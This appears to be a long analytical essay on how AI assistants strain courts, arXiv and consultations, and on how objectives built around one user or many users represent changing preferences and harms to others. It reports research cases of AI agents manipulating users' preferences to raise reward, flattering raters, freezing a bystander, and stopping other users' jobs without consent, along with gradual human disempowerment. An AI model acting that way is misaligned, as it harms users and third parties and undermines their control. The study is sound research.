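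Governments responded in just over half of the 84 cases. They most often adopted AI tools of their own, usually for a single step. In 17 percent of cases they made applying harder. Australia, for example, considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese officials blocked some internet addresses from commenting on an energy plan. Schmitz and colleagues consider the strain moderate so far and expect that such measures could stop most floods. But fees and in-person appointments deter poor people and those who struggle with computers more than others, so these measures can cancel the gain in access for the people who needed it most.

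Officials in Germany and Japan also dismissed consultation responses in batches. This saves work, but they may dismiss an objection that a resident wrote herself because it arrived among thousands of others.

### Going to court without a lawyer

When submissions to the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* rose to five times the usual number in 2023, it stopped accepting them for a time, which a court can't simply do. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, quote the magazine's editor, Neil Clarke: "we can't hear the people we're trying to listen to."

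*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analyzed about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts since late 2007, excluding those brought by prisoners.

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases filed by plaintiffs without a lawyer | 11.3% | 16.9% |
| Cases filed without a lawyer, per quarter | 4,152 | 6,423 |
| Cases filed with a lawyer, per quarter | 31,654 | 30,637 |
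| Self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver | 42.3% | 35.9% |

The share had barely moved for years, then began to rise by about three percentage points a year. It rose most in civil rights and a group of other cases based on federal statutes, and hardly at all in patent and other intellectual property cases.

Cohen-Sasson then looked for signs of AI, such as very even sentence lengths and words that chatbots favor, in complaints from the two categories that had grown most. Among complaints that people had written without a court form, the share with these signs was about 14 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release. Complaints with the signs cited more law, but among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of those with the signs and 53.6 percent of those without. Too few cases reached a clear judgment to compare how often plaintiffs won, which was in about 3 of 47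 cases with the signs and 28 of 333 without.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that assistants can turn an incoherent legal complaint into a readable one, but can also add made-up legal authorities. An assistant that made no mistakes would leave those out. But if someone with a hopeless case asked only for a complaint, it would write her a good one, and a judge would still have to read it.

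Shah and Levy found that the workload had grown faster than the number of cases. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158 percent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Each entry is a motion, an order or some other step that takes up a court's time.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes that AI explains the rise in self-represented filings. The filings started to increase in 2021, household debt was growing, and in 2025 federal agencies dropped many cases that they might once have brought on people's behalf. Cohen-Sasson's models account for the pandemic and for differences between districts and types of case, but not for debt or the dropped federal cases. The response also criticizes AI detectors, which often flag the writing of non-native English speakers. That objection is weaker here because Shah and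 Levy's detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. Many plaintiffs probably use AI, but it is less clear how many would have stayed out of court without it.

Another part of the response is that people who sue without a lawyer should not be called a burden. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports from Shah and Levy's data that 23 percent of self-represented cases now end in a settlement, up from 20 percent, while dismissals rose from 60 to 63 percent and wins stayed below 1 percent. Applied to Cohen-Sasson's counts, which cover a slightly different set of cases, these shares would mean that settlements rose from about 830 to 1,480 a quarter and dismissals from about 2,490 to 4,050. More people would get something from suing, but the number who get nothing would have grown by more than twice as much. Even a plaintiff who loses has had a hearing of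 sorts, which Cohen-Sasson counts as a benefit in itself. The share of fee waivers has fallen, which suggests that the poorest plaintiffs do not account for most of the growth.

### Two papers a month

Scientists also have more to read. arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support requests for its staff and volunteer moderators. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its procedures and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

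Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to how much time volunteers have, not to how much science people are doing. Rejected papers also count toward the limit. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large teams to take turns submitting, which a researcher who works alone can't do.

arXiv already had a rule aimed at quality. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-written errors that they clearly haven't checked, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports. Perfect assistants would make that rule unnecessary, but they would produce even more papers worth reading, and other scientists would still have to find the time to test them.

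Institutions could use AI to read the comments they receive. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a revision of a US air-quality standard that took three years and drew 700,000 comments, and suggests that agencies could use AI to process so much text. A count of supporters and opponents would miss the baker's remark about his deliveries. A good summary would include it, but the baker would also need a way to find out whether anyone had considered it.

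### When institutions need people less

Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could gradually lose influence over institutions that no longer need them, which they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. People also influence them without trying, because institutions can't function without human work and thought. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence could weaken.

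| System | Why it needs people now | What AI could change | How the loss could spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | They do the work and buy most of what it produces | Wages shrink, and so does people's say over what companies make | Companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion |
| Culture | They create ideas and pass them on | AI creates, selects and spreads more of them | People find it harder to agree on a response |
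| State | They pay taxes, staff its offices and can refuse orders | Taxes come from AI profits, and machines do more of the policing | Governments gain power over people's incomes and what they read |

The closest precedent is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and tends to depend less on its citizens' consent than a state funded by their taxes. Labor has received about 60 percent of US GDP for more than a century. If that share fell toward zero, the government would have less reason to keep people educated, productive and content.

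Trying to repair one system can weaken another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People could live well, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. If they used the government to protect their culture from AI, they would also give the government more control over what they could say.

A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each manager has a reason to delegate a little more to AI. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people can lose influence this way even while every AI system meets the goals its users set. In their milder scenario, people become richer but have less say over what happens. In the extreme one, people can no longer afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on incentives and historical comparisons, and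 acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to measure the loss of influence.

### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to the assumption in this story that every feedback makes matters worse and people hardly resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Countries also differ. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China keeps tighter control over how companies deploy AI, so Jedlička doubts that the same loss would occur everywhere and last forever. Jedlička still thinks that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious conflict before it arrives.

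A simple equation shows how much depends on resistance. Let d be the share of human influence that AI removes directly from each of the three systems, k the part of a loss in one system that spreads to each of the others, and r the part that people win back by resisting. The total loss L in each system is then

L = d + 2kL − rL, so L = d / (1 − 2k + r).

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If d is 10 percent, k is 0.4 and nobody resists, the loss grows to 50 percent. If r is 0.3 instead, the loss stops at 20 percent. If k reaches 0.5 and nobody resists, the loss keeps growing until it is total.

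Jedlička is right that r is not zero, but it may shrink over time. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and AI could remove that need. Jedlička also concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, while people still have work to withhold. Resistance also requires people to agree on what they want, which is harder if they have stopped meeting and if the channels for complaint are full.

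Caputo expects institutions to adapt, given the right laws. Congress created the first modern federal regulator in 1887 to deal with the railroads. As government became more technical, courts and lawmakers made agencies keep records, give reasons and disclose information, though those rules also became numerous and hard to follow. AI could let judges, legislators and citizens question a huge record with little effort. But Caputo distinguishes being able to understand a decision from being able to hold someone accountable for it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a government that no longer needed its citizens could explain its decisions fully and still ignore their replies.

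### A statement written by a machine

AI may also help people deliberate. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate decisions come from a free exchange of reasons. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. The AI drafted statements that the whole group might accept, the members criticized the leading one, and the AI revised it.

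Across the experiments, which involved 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together. The successful statements included dissenting views as well as the majority's. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

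In the main street example, such a system could do some things better than a town meeting. A shy baker might write down what he would never say in public, and the AI could combine his remark with the parent's and propose closing the street from noon. It would also give equal attention to someone who works evenings. Unlike an assistant that advises one voter, it works for the group, so it can look for a plan that no resident would have thought to request.

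But the members wrote to the AI, not to one another. The baker would not have to answer the grocer, and a resident who lost would know that the AI had considered her view, but not that her neighbors had. A statement can also win agreement by leaving out the hardest point. The experiments mainly measured preference and agreement, not whether a group gets better or worse at settling its next dispute without the AI. To find that out, researchers would have to test groups afterwards without it, as Bastani and colleagues did with students who had practiced math with a chatbot.

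How much this loss matters depends on what deliberation is for. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose using deliberative tools to guide governments and powerful AI by "the will of humanity", which they define as the set of every person's considered preferences about all possible futures. They take their idea of deliberation from Thomas Hobbes, who described it as something that happens within one person before she acts, so they also count preferences formed without discussion. They leave open how to combine the preferences. If deliberation only serves to discover what people want, a machine that did this accurately could replace much of the discussion. If people also need to answer one another to accept a decision and correct it later, the machine's account of what they want is more useful as a draft for them to argue about.

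## What an objective built around one person can represent

An AI that acts on what people want needs a definition of success, which researchers usually write as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action and its result. The AI looks for the course of action with the highest expected total. An obedient assistant's objective in effect counts only whether it carried out the current request. An objective could cover much more of one user's life, including her future skills and how her wishes change, so that some of the harms of obedience would lower the AI's score.

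### Practicing today for tomorrow

Suppose a programmer can delegate today's work to an AI, which is worth 10 to her, or do it herself for practice, which is worth 6. Tomorrow the AI will be missing with probability p. If it is, she will get 6 if she practiced and −4 if she didn't. If the AI is there, she will get 10 either way. Over the two days she can expect:

- from delegating, 10 + 10(1 − p) − 4p = 20 − 14p
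- from practicing, 6 + 10(1 − p) + 6p = 16 − 4p

An AI that counts only today's score always delegates, because 10 is more than 6. An AI that counts both days' scores delegates only if p is below 0.4. It accounts for the harm to her skill without a special rule, because that harm lowers tomorrow's score.

The same calculation can show that there is no harm. If the AI fails one day in a hundred, delegating gives her 19.86 and practicing 15.96, so she is right to delegate, as most drivers are right to rely on satellite navigation. The threshold also depends on how long a skill lasts and why she wants it. If one day's practice kept her skill fresh for ten later days, and she had no other chance to practice, she should delegate only if p were below 0.04. If being able to program is also worth 3 to her for its own sake, the two-day threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.1.

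An AI would have to estimate these numbers, and most experiments on skill are too short to supply them. It would also have to act on its estimates. If she asks for finished code when practice would serve her better, it could tell her so and write the code anyway. It could also hold back, as GPT Tutor did in the Turkish math trial, but then it would be following its objective instead of her instruction.

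### When the person who judges changes

The programmer judges both days by the same standard, but people's standards can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. An AI that follows her later request places the order, which breaks the instruction she gave for requests like this one.

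Carroll and colleagues make these conflicts precise by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of planning. It consists of the states the world can be in, the available actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and one reward function. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's own state, written θ, which covers anything that affects how she judges events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. A person in one state can also judge what happens to her in another, so Alice today has a view on what she should eat once she has stopped caring.

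In their main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist, and if it doesn't, he returns to his normal self. Normal Bob scores being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI adds up the scores that Bob gives at the time, it gets these totals:

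| Number of steps | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The AI receives a reward of −100 once, for influencing Bob, and 100 at each step afterwards. Over n steps, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist gives the AI 90n − 200 more reward than not influencing him, which is a net gain from the third step.

A longer horizon protected the programmer's skill, but here it makes changing Bob worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for simple cases in which a person can change only once and can't change back. If her average score would be higher after the change, an AI that adds up her scores as they come and looks far enough ahead will always bring the change about.

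An AI that followed Bob's original wishes would protect him, but the same approach fails Derek, whose story Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it unless his AI motivates him. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores every step at −10. An AI that follows his original ambition still makes him a poet and keeps him one.

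### Eight ways to choose a judge

Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous, meaning that no course of action is best by every standard the person could come to hold. Someone therefore has to decide which standard counts, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do so. In the table, r(t, θ) is the score the person would give step t if she were in state θ. She starts in θ₀, is in θₜ at step t and ends in θₙ. P(t, θ) is the probability that she would be in θ at step t if the AI did nothing, and θ* is a state someone has chosen as the right one to score from. Bob starts as his normal self, and the AI looks at least three steps ahead, except under the myopic objective.

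| Objective | What the AI maximizes | What happens to Bob | What happens to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r(t, θₜ) | Becomes a conspiracy theorist | Left alone |
| Final | Σ r(t, θₙ) | Becomes a conspiracy theorist | Becomes a poet |
| Initial | Σ r(t, θ₀) | Left alone | Becomes a poet |
| Natural-shift | Σ P(t, θ) · r(t, θ), over all t and θ | Left alone | Becomes a poet |
| Constrained | Σ r(t, θₜ), using only plans that leave the natural course of θ unchanged | Left alone | Left alone |
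| Myopic | r(t, θₜ), one step at a time | Left alone | Becomes a poet |
| Privileged | Σ r(t, θ*) | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| Pareto with unambiguous desirability | No single sum; for every θ, Σ r(t, θ) must be at least what doing nothing would give | Left alone | Left alone |

The real-time objective is appealing because the person living through each moment judges it. But it also rewards the AI for turning her into someone who gives higher scores, even if she never wants it to. Suppose a user can be calm or excited. When calm, she scores being left alone at 5 and being stirred up at 0. When excited, she scores them at 25 and 20. She prefers to be left alone in both moods, but the AI will keep stirring her up because that earns 20 a step, while leaving her calm earns 5. Carroll and colleagues, who supply these numbers without the moods, think an AI should respect a wish that all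 of a person's selves share. Recommender systems come close to the real-time objective when developers train them by trial and error to maximize clicks over time, since each click reflects what the user wants when she makes it.

Under the final objective, people judge in hindsight, when they usually know more. It also gives the AI the most room to influence them, because only the preferences they end up with count. In Bob's case, one step is enough. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he scores that step at 100, while normal Bob would have scored being left alone at 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which a rater reads a whole answer before judging it. An answer that flatters or misleads the rater can change her opinion and so earn a better rating. The comparison is loose, since the rater is often not the user. If a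 whole answer counts as one step, the same training fits the myopic objective instead.

The initial objective can give an AI a reason to influence people even though their later preferences don't count, because satisfying the first preference may require changing it, as in Derek's case. The objective can also lock people into their initial preferences. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would have worked to keep him one. Similarly, if developers train a chatbot to satisfy a therapy patient's initial preferences over many conversations, it may encourage unhealthy ways of thinking that he endorsed at first but would otherwise have come to question.

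The natural-shift objective allows for growth by using the preferences people would have developed without the AI. Derek would have kept his ambition, so this objective still makes him a poet. The constrained objective rules out any influence on how preferences develop, which saves Derek but would make a tutor or a therapy chatbot nearly useless, since people use those in order to change. Both objectives also need a definition of doing nothing, which is hard to give for a news feed because it has to show something.

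The myopic objective is the closest of the eight to instruction alignment, because the AI serves the present wish and ignores the future. It has no reason to change Bob for a later benefit. But it still allows influence that is rewarded immediately, such as clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. A system can also look myopic but act as if it plans ahead. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealized conditions, this happens when a recommender picks each video for its predicted effect on the whole session's viewing time and its developers keep retraining it on the results.

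The best-known privileged objective is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The AI would aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Yudkowsky meant humanity's shared wishes, but Carroll and colleagues apply the idea to a single person. Its appeal is that a better-informed Bob might see through the conspiracy theories, and a better-informed Derek might know what a poet's life is like. But nobody can ask a person what she would want in that state, so an AI would have to infer it from what she does now, separating her wishes from her mistakes. A method that treats every move as intended will conclude that a weak chess player is trying to lose. To correct this, researchers need a theory of which choices are errors, and Carroll and colleagues cite work showing that in general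 no method can learn people's biases from their behavior alone. Whoever picks θ* is also making a moral decision about what is good for the user.

Pareto with unambiguous desirability doesn't require choosing one self to evaluate the AI's plans. The AI may follow a plan only if every self the person could become would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, it chooses one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but every self Taylor could become agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the AI may encourage either one. The idea generalizes a test by Pettigrew, who holds that a nudge is acceptable if the person approves of it both before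 and after. The objective's weakness is that a single dissenting self can block any plan, so for Bob and Derek the AI can only do nothing.

### The same numbers with a different story

Doing nothing seems right for Bob. Carroll and colleagues then describe Diana, who is tired, scrolling through her phone on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her. If it nudges her anyway, she works out, feels energetic and wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired. Every score is the same as in Bob's case. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, and at least some would want it to nudge Diana, but a formula that uses only the scores has to treat them alike.

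One reply is that the model omits important facts, such as that exercise is good for Diana and that the conspiracy theories are false. A fuller description could include them, but someone would have to decide which facts matter on every subject people bring to an assistant and find a way to measure them. For example, whether the AI could have argued Bob into the opposite view just as easily depends on how it persuades him, which the scores don't measure.

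Carroll and colleagues also prove that once someone has decided how to score a whole history, including every change in θ, an ordinary reward function can express that decision if the AI keeps a full record of what has happened. An objective built around one person can therefore represent changes in her preferences, but somebody has to decide beforehand which changes are welcome.

These examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. People help one another reasonably well without a theory of which of a friend's selves should count. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI could make similarly acceptable compromises.

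### An assistant that is unsure what its user wants

The AI in these examples knows every reward function and only has to choose among them, but a real assistant has to find out what its user wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this task as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with probabilities for what it might be. At each step both act, and each sees what the other did. Because they share the reward, the robot benefits from learning what she wants and she benefits from teaching it, so neither needs a separate incentive.

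In one of their examples, a human makes two items, each a paper clip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a clip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she ignores the robot, she makes two clips, worth 1.04. A robot that starts with no idea of her taste and assumes she is simply making what she likes best will guess that a clip is worth about 0.75 to her. It then makes 90 clips, which are worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her total is 51 instead of 47.84 because she gave up 0.04 at first to show the robot what she wanted.

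An assistant built this way would treat the student's request for an essay as incomplete evidence of what she wants. It could take account of her skills without a developer deciding for her how much they matter. But planning in such games usually takes too much computation to do while the user waits. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for problems in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step.

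The original game makes two strong assumptions about the human: she knows her own reward function, and it never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the function's parameters "static". Someone who asks an assistant whether to leave her partner may not know what she wants. The second assumption matters when the assistant affects what the user wants. If a suggested sentence makes the woman in the family quarrel angrier with her brother, an assistant that assumes her wishes are fixed will treat the new anger as better evidence of what she wanted all along.

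### Preferences that change during the game

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) extends these games to preferences that change. The human and the assistant play many rounds, and she may want something different in each. The paper gives efficient methods for the two to learn to work together, even without agreeing on a code beforehand. Its benchmark is about 63 percent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved in hindsight, and the two players' average shortfall from it shrinks toward zero as they keep playing. No efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held assumption about computation is false.

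This guarantee requires the whole sequence of preferences to be settled before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no method can keep the losses small in every game if the preferences can be chosen to do the most damage given the earlier rounds. Suppose the user may want any of three things but has only two signals for telling the assistant which. An opponent who chose what she wants after studying the earlier rounds could hold the pair to success in half the rounds on average. In hindsight, some fixed code would have got her what she wanted in at least two-thirds of the rounds, so the pair would fall short of that code by at least a sixth of the rounds, however long they played.

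Actual losses may be much smaller, because real preferences change in response to an assistant but are not chosen to defeat it. The more basic problem is that the game uses the real-time objective, which scores each round by what the user wants at the time. If the assistant could change her preferences, it might raise the score by making her easier to satisfy, as in Bob's case.

Kanwal and Tran doubt that a person has a single reward function to learn, even at one moment. They describe preferences as having four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Asking someone which of these matters most can itself shape the answer. They cite experiments in which people favored a medical treatment more when told the chance of survival than when told the chance of death, although the odds were identical. An assistant that asks "Do you want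 to finish this quickly?" may get a different answer from one that asks "Do you want to learn how to do this?"

Users can also try to steer an AI that is learning from them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a person whose rational side decides whether to engage with what an algorithm offers, while her impulsive side decides for how long. For example, she wants calm music while she works, but she also likes a singer whose songs distract her. If she listens to the singer for 20 minutes at a time and to calm music for 10, and the algorithm is designed to maximize her listening time, she has to turn the singer down more than half the time to make calm music the algorithm's better choice. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now, so in Shirali's model this is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. If she doesn't, the algorithm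 in effect aligns her with its own objective. Even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show that she objects, can greatly reduce how far ahead she needs to look.

An obedient assistant would remove most of this burden, because she could ask for calm music, but she would still have to realize that the singer was distracting her.

### Losses of a cent

Even if the AI solves all these problems, an objective built around one person can't represent harms that fall mostly on other people, like the delays on Pigou's two roads. Suppose 10,000 people share a pool of knowledge. Each can save $5 worth of effort by asking an AI, but each person who asks costs every member of the group, herself included, one cent. Her choice costs her one cent and the others a total of $99.99. If everyone asks, each person gains $5 and loses $100.

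Even if each of them had an AI that looked decades ahead, counted the right future selves and had no uncertainty about what she wanted, it would still correctly tell her to take the $5, because taking it leaves her $4.99 better off whatever the others do. A longer horizon changed the advice in the programmer's case because her practice today affected her own work tomorrow. No horizon is long enough to change it here, because hardly any of the harm each person does comes back to her.

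Her objective could include the other people if she cared about them. Even valuing a stranger's dollar at five cents of her own would be just about enough to make her decline. But her AI would also need information about the loss. Nobody notices a missing cent, so nobody complains, gives a lower rating or behaves differently. An AI that learns what each person values from her reactions would therefore estimate the harm from each choice as zero, and the total harm from all 10,000 choices as zero too.

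## What an objective built around many people can represent

An objective that added up everyone's gains and losses would count a one-cent loss to each of 10,000 people. Its designers would also have to decide how much weight to give each person and how to find out what people want. Two experiments show what can go wrong when assistants serve one person among several.

### The bystander

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked toward a goal square, and a new goal appeared whenever one of them arrived. The assistant learned to help only the user.

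The researchers measured the bystander's control over her surroundings by her empowerment, which in the technical sense is how much a person's actions can affect what happens next:

E = I(A; S).

Here A is her next three actions, S is the state of the grid afterwards, and I is their mutual information, or how much an observer learns about S from knowing A. Suppose she is equally likely to take any of four routes. If they lead to four different squares, E is 2 bits. If boxes block her so that every route ends in the same place, E is 0. By the paper's definition, an assistant disempowers her if her total empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

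Some assistants inferred the user's goal and helped her reach it. Others maximized her empowerment. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* so that an assistant would not have to guess what a person wants. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost control.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
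|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

If any loss counts, however small, an assistant that helps the bystander as often as it harms her could produce a rate near 50 percent, but not the 96 percent. In the runs the researchers examined, the assistant froze the bystander whenever she tried to move near the user. They suspect it treated her movements as noise. The assistants that maximized the user's empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less reason to stop her.

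In another layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box. The user never needed that corner, so the assistant left the box where it was. Perfect obedience would not prevent this harm, because an assistant that does only what its user asks has no reason to free anyone else.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of both people's empowerment. They compared the two kinds of assistant in 106 layouts where the one serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. They weighted the two people equally, and they acknowledge that the problem doesn't determine whose control should count for more. The experiments used a grid of 25 squares, which is far simpler than real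 settings.

### One coordinator or an agent for each user

Bystanders may have agents of their own. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The teams did worse in all four settings. The table gives the results for three of them, with Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second.

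| What the users shared | Measure of success | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| A queue for software fixes before a release | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| A fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |

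In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one member made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honored these requests about twice as often as the teams did.

Much of the gap came from the agents' incompetence. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. In the group bookings, the agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but about half the time it checked out before the message arrived. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73.1 percent of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 45.5 percent when they reran them without that change. Agents also made unfounded claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' runs, according to an AI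 judge whose verdicts nobody checked against human judgments.

At the clinic, agents often offered urgent patients a later date or a place on a waiting list. Clearer instructions to book these patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised the teams' success rates to 95.3 and 91.8 percent, above the coordinator's. An agent that did exactly what its user asked would not have needed the clearer instructions.

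Other failures came from real conflicts between users. In one scenario, four researchers wanted 288 million tokens of AI output from a budget of 100 million, so even perfect agents would have had to leave jobs unfinished. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more value overall, though not for the person whose job an agent had stopped.

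In the software queue, the teams often merged less important fixes before more important ones. The teams did better than the coordinator when the agents learned the release manager's order of priority and, in the case of Sonnet 5 agents, also learned that they should drop the last fix. So separate agents can serve a group well if they share a ranking that covers everyone. But an agent that obeyed only its own user would have no reason to put her fix last. Paliskara and colleagues did not measure how much of the gap such conflicts would still cause if every agent were competent.

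A coordinator also faces these conflicts, but has to settle them itself. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that the interfaces it tested put everyone's messages into a single role meant for one user. A model that treats a group as one user has no rule for handling disagreements between members.

### Half of a thousand users

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI directly aligned if it pursues the goals of whoever runs it, and socially aligned if its goals take account of everyone it affects. The two can differ widely even without incompetence or conflict.

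Suppose 1,000 people each ask an assistant for an idea. The standard idea is worth 10 to each of them, and another is worth 9. Variety helps everyone, so each person who switches to the other idea, up to a total of 500, adds 0.01 to everybody's payoff, including her own. If s people switch, and s is at most 500, then

- a person with the standard idea gets 10 + 0.01s
- a person with the other idea gets 9 + 0.01s
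- the average is 10 + 0.009s

A person who switches from the standard idea to a worse one loses 1 point and gains only 0.01, so nobody asks to switch and everyone gets 10. If half switched, those who kept the standard idea would get 15 and those who switched would get 14, which is still 4 more than they get when nobody switches. The average would be 14.5.

All 1,000 people may care about variety, which would be worth 5 to each of them, half as much as the standard idea. But one person's request produces only 0.01 of it. Agreeing to switch in equal numbers would not help, because anyone who then asked for the standard idea would move from 14 to almost 15.

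An objective that adds up all the payoffs represents the loss easily. Each of the first 500 switches lowers one user's payoff by 1 and brings the group 10, so an AI with this objective would give the other idea to 500 people. It would be indifferent between always choosing the same 500 and letting people take turns, because the total is the same. To prefer taking turns, it would need an objective that also depends on how the payoffs are distributed. Tossing a coin for each user would be fair and nearly as good, with an average of about 14.44 instead of 14.5, because sometimes fewer than 500 people would switch.

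All of these arrangements require the AI to give some people an idea that is not the best one for them, even if they asked for the best. The social objective therefore conflicts with obeying each user, although everyone ends up better off than if the AI had obeyed.

Korinek and Balwit describe an ideal in which society has a complete rule for combining everyone's welfare. They consider it unattainable, and think that in practice AI can follow only a partial ranking of outcomes. A partial ranking is enough to place half switching above nobody switching, since everyone does better. It may not settle who gets 15 and who gets 14.

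### Learning from what several people do

An AI would also have to learn these payoffs. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game, in which a robot helps one human, to any number of people. In the version the paper analyzes, each person first acts on her own while the robot watches. The robot then infers what each person values and acts to maximize the sum of their payoffs.

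When a robot serves one person, they both do best if it learns her true preferences, but when it serves several, each person may exaggerate her likes and dislikes to tilt its behavior in her favor. The researchers compare this with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. In less than 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments, partly by feeding it extreme examples. The researchers also give an efficient way to compute the most effective exaggeration for one common family of learning methods, so finding it is less difficult in those cases than it might seem.

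The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that no complete fix exists. Roughly, if honesty is always a person's best strategy, the method must let one person choose the result, restrict the result to two options, or pick at random between rules of these kinds.

Fickinger and colleagues get around the theorem by making people experience the consequences of their own demonstrations. An office worker who orders anchovies to influence the robot's choice of office lunches has to eat anchovies that day. If people care enough about what happens to them while the robot watches, demonstrating their true preferences is always their best strategy. In a simple vote with three people and three options, giving these consequences as much weight as the outcome of the vote reduces the share of cases in which someone can gain by lying from one-third to one-ninth.

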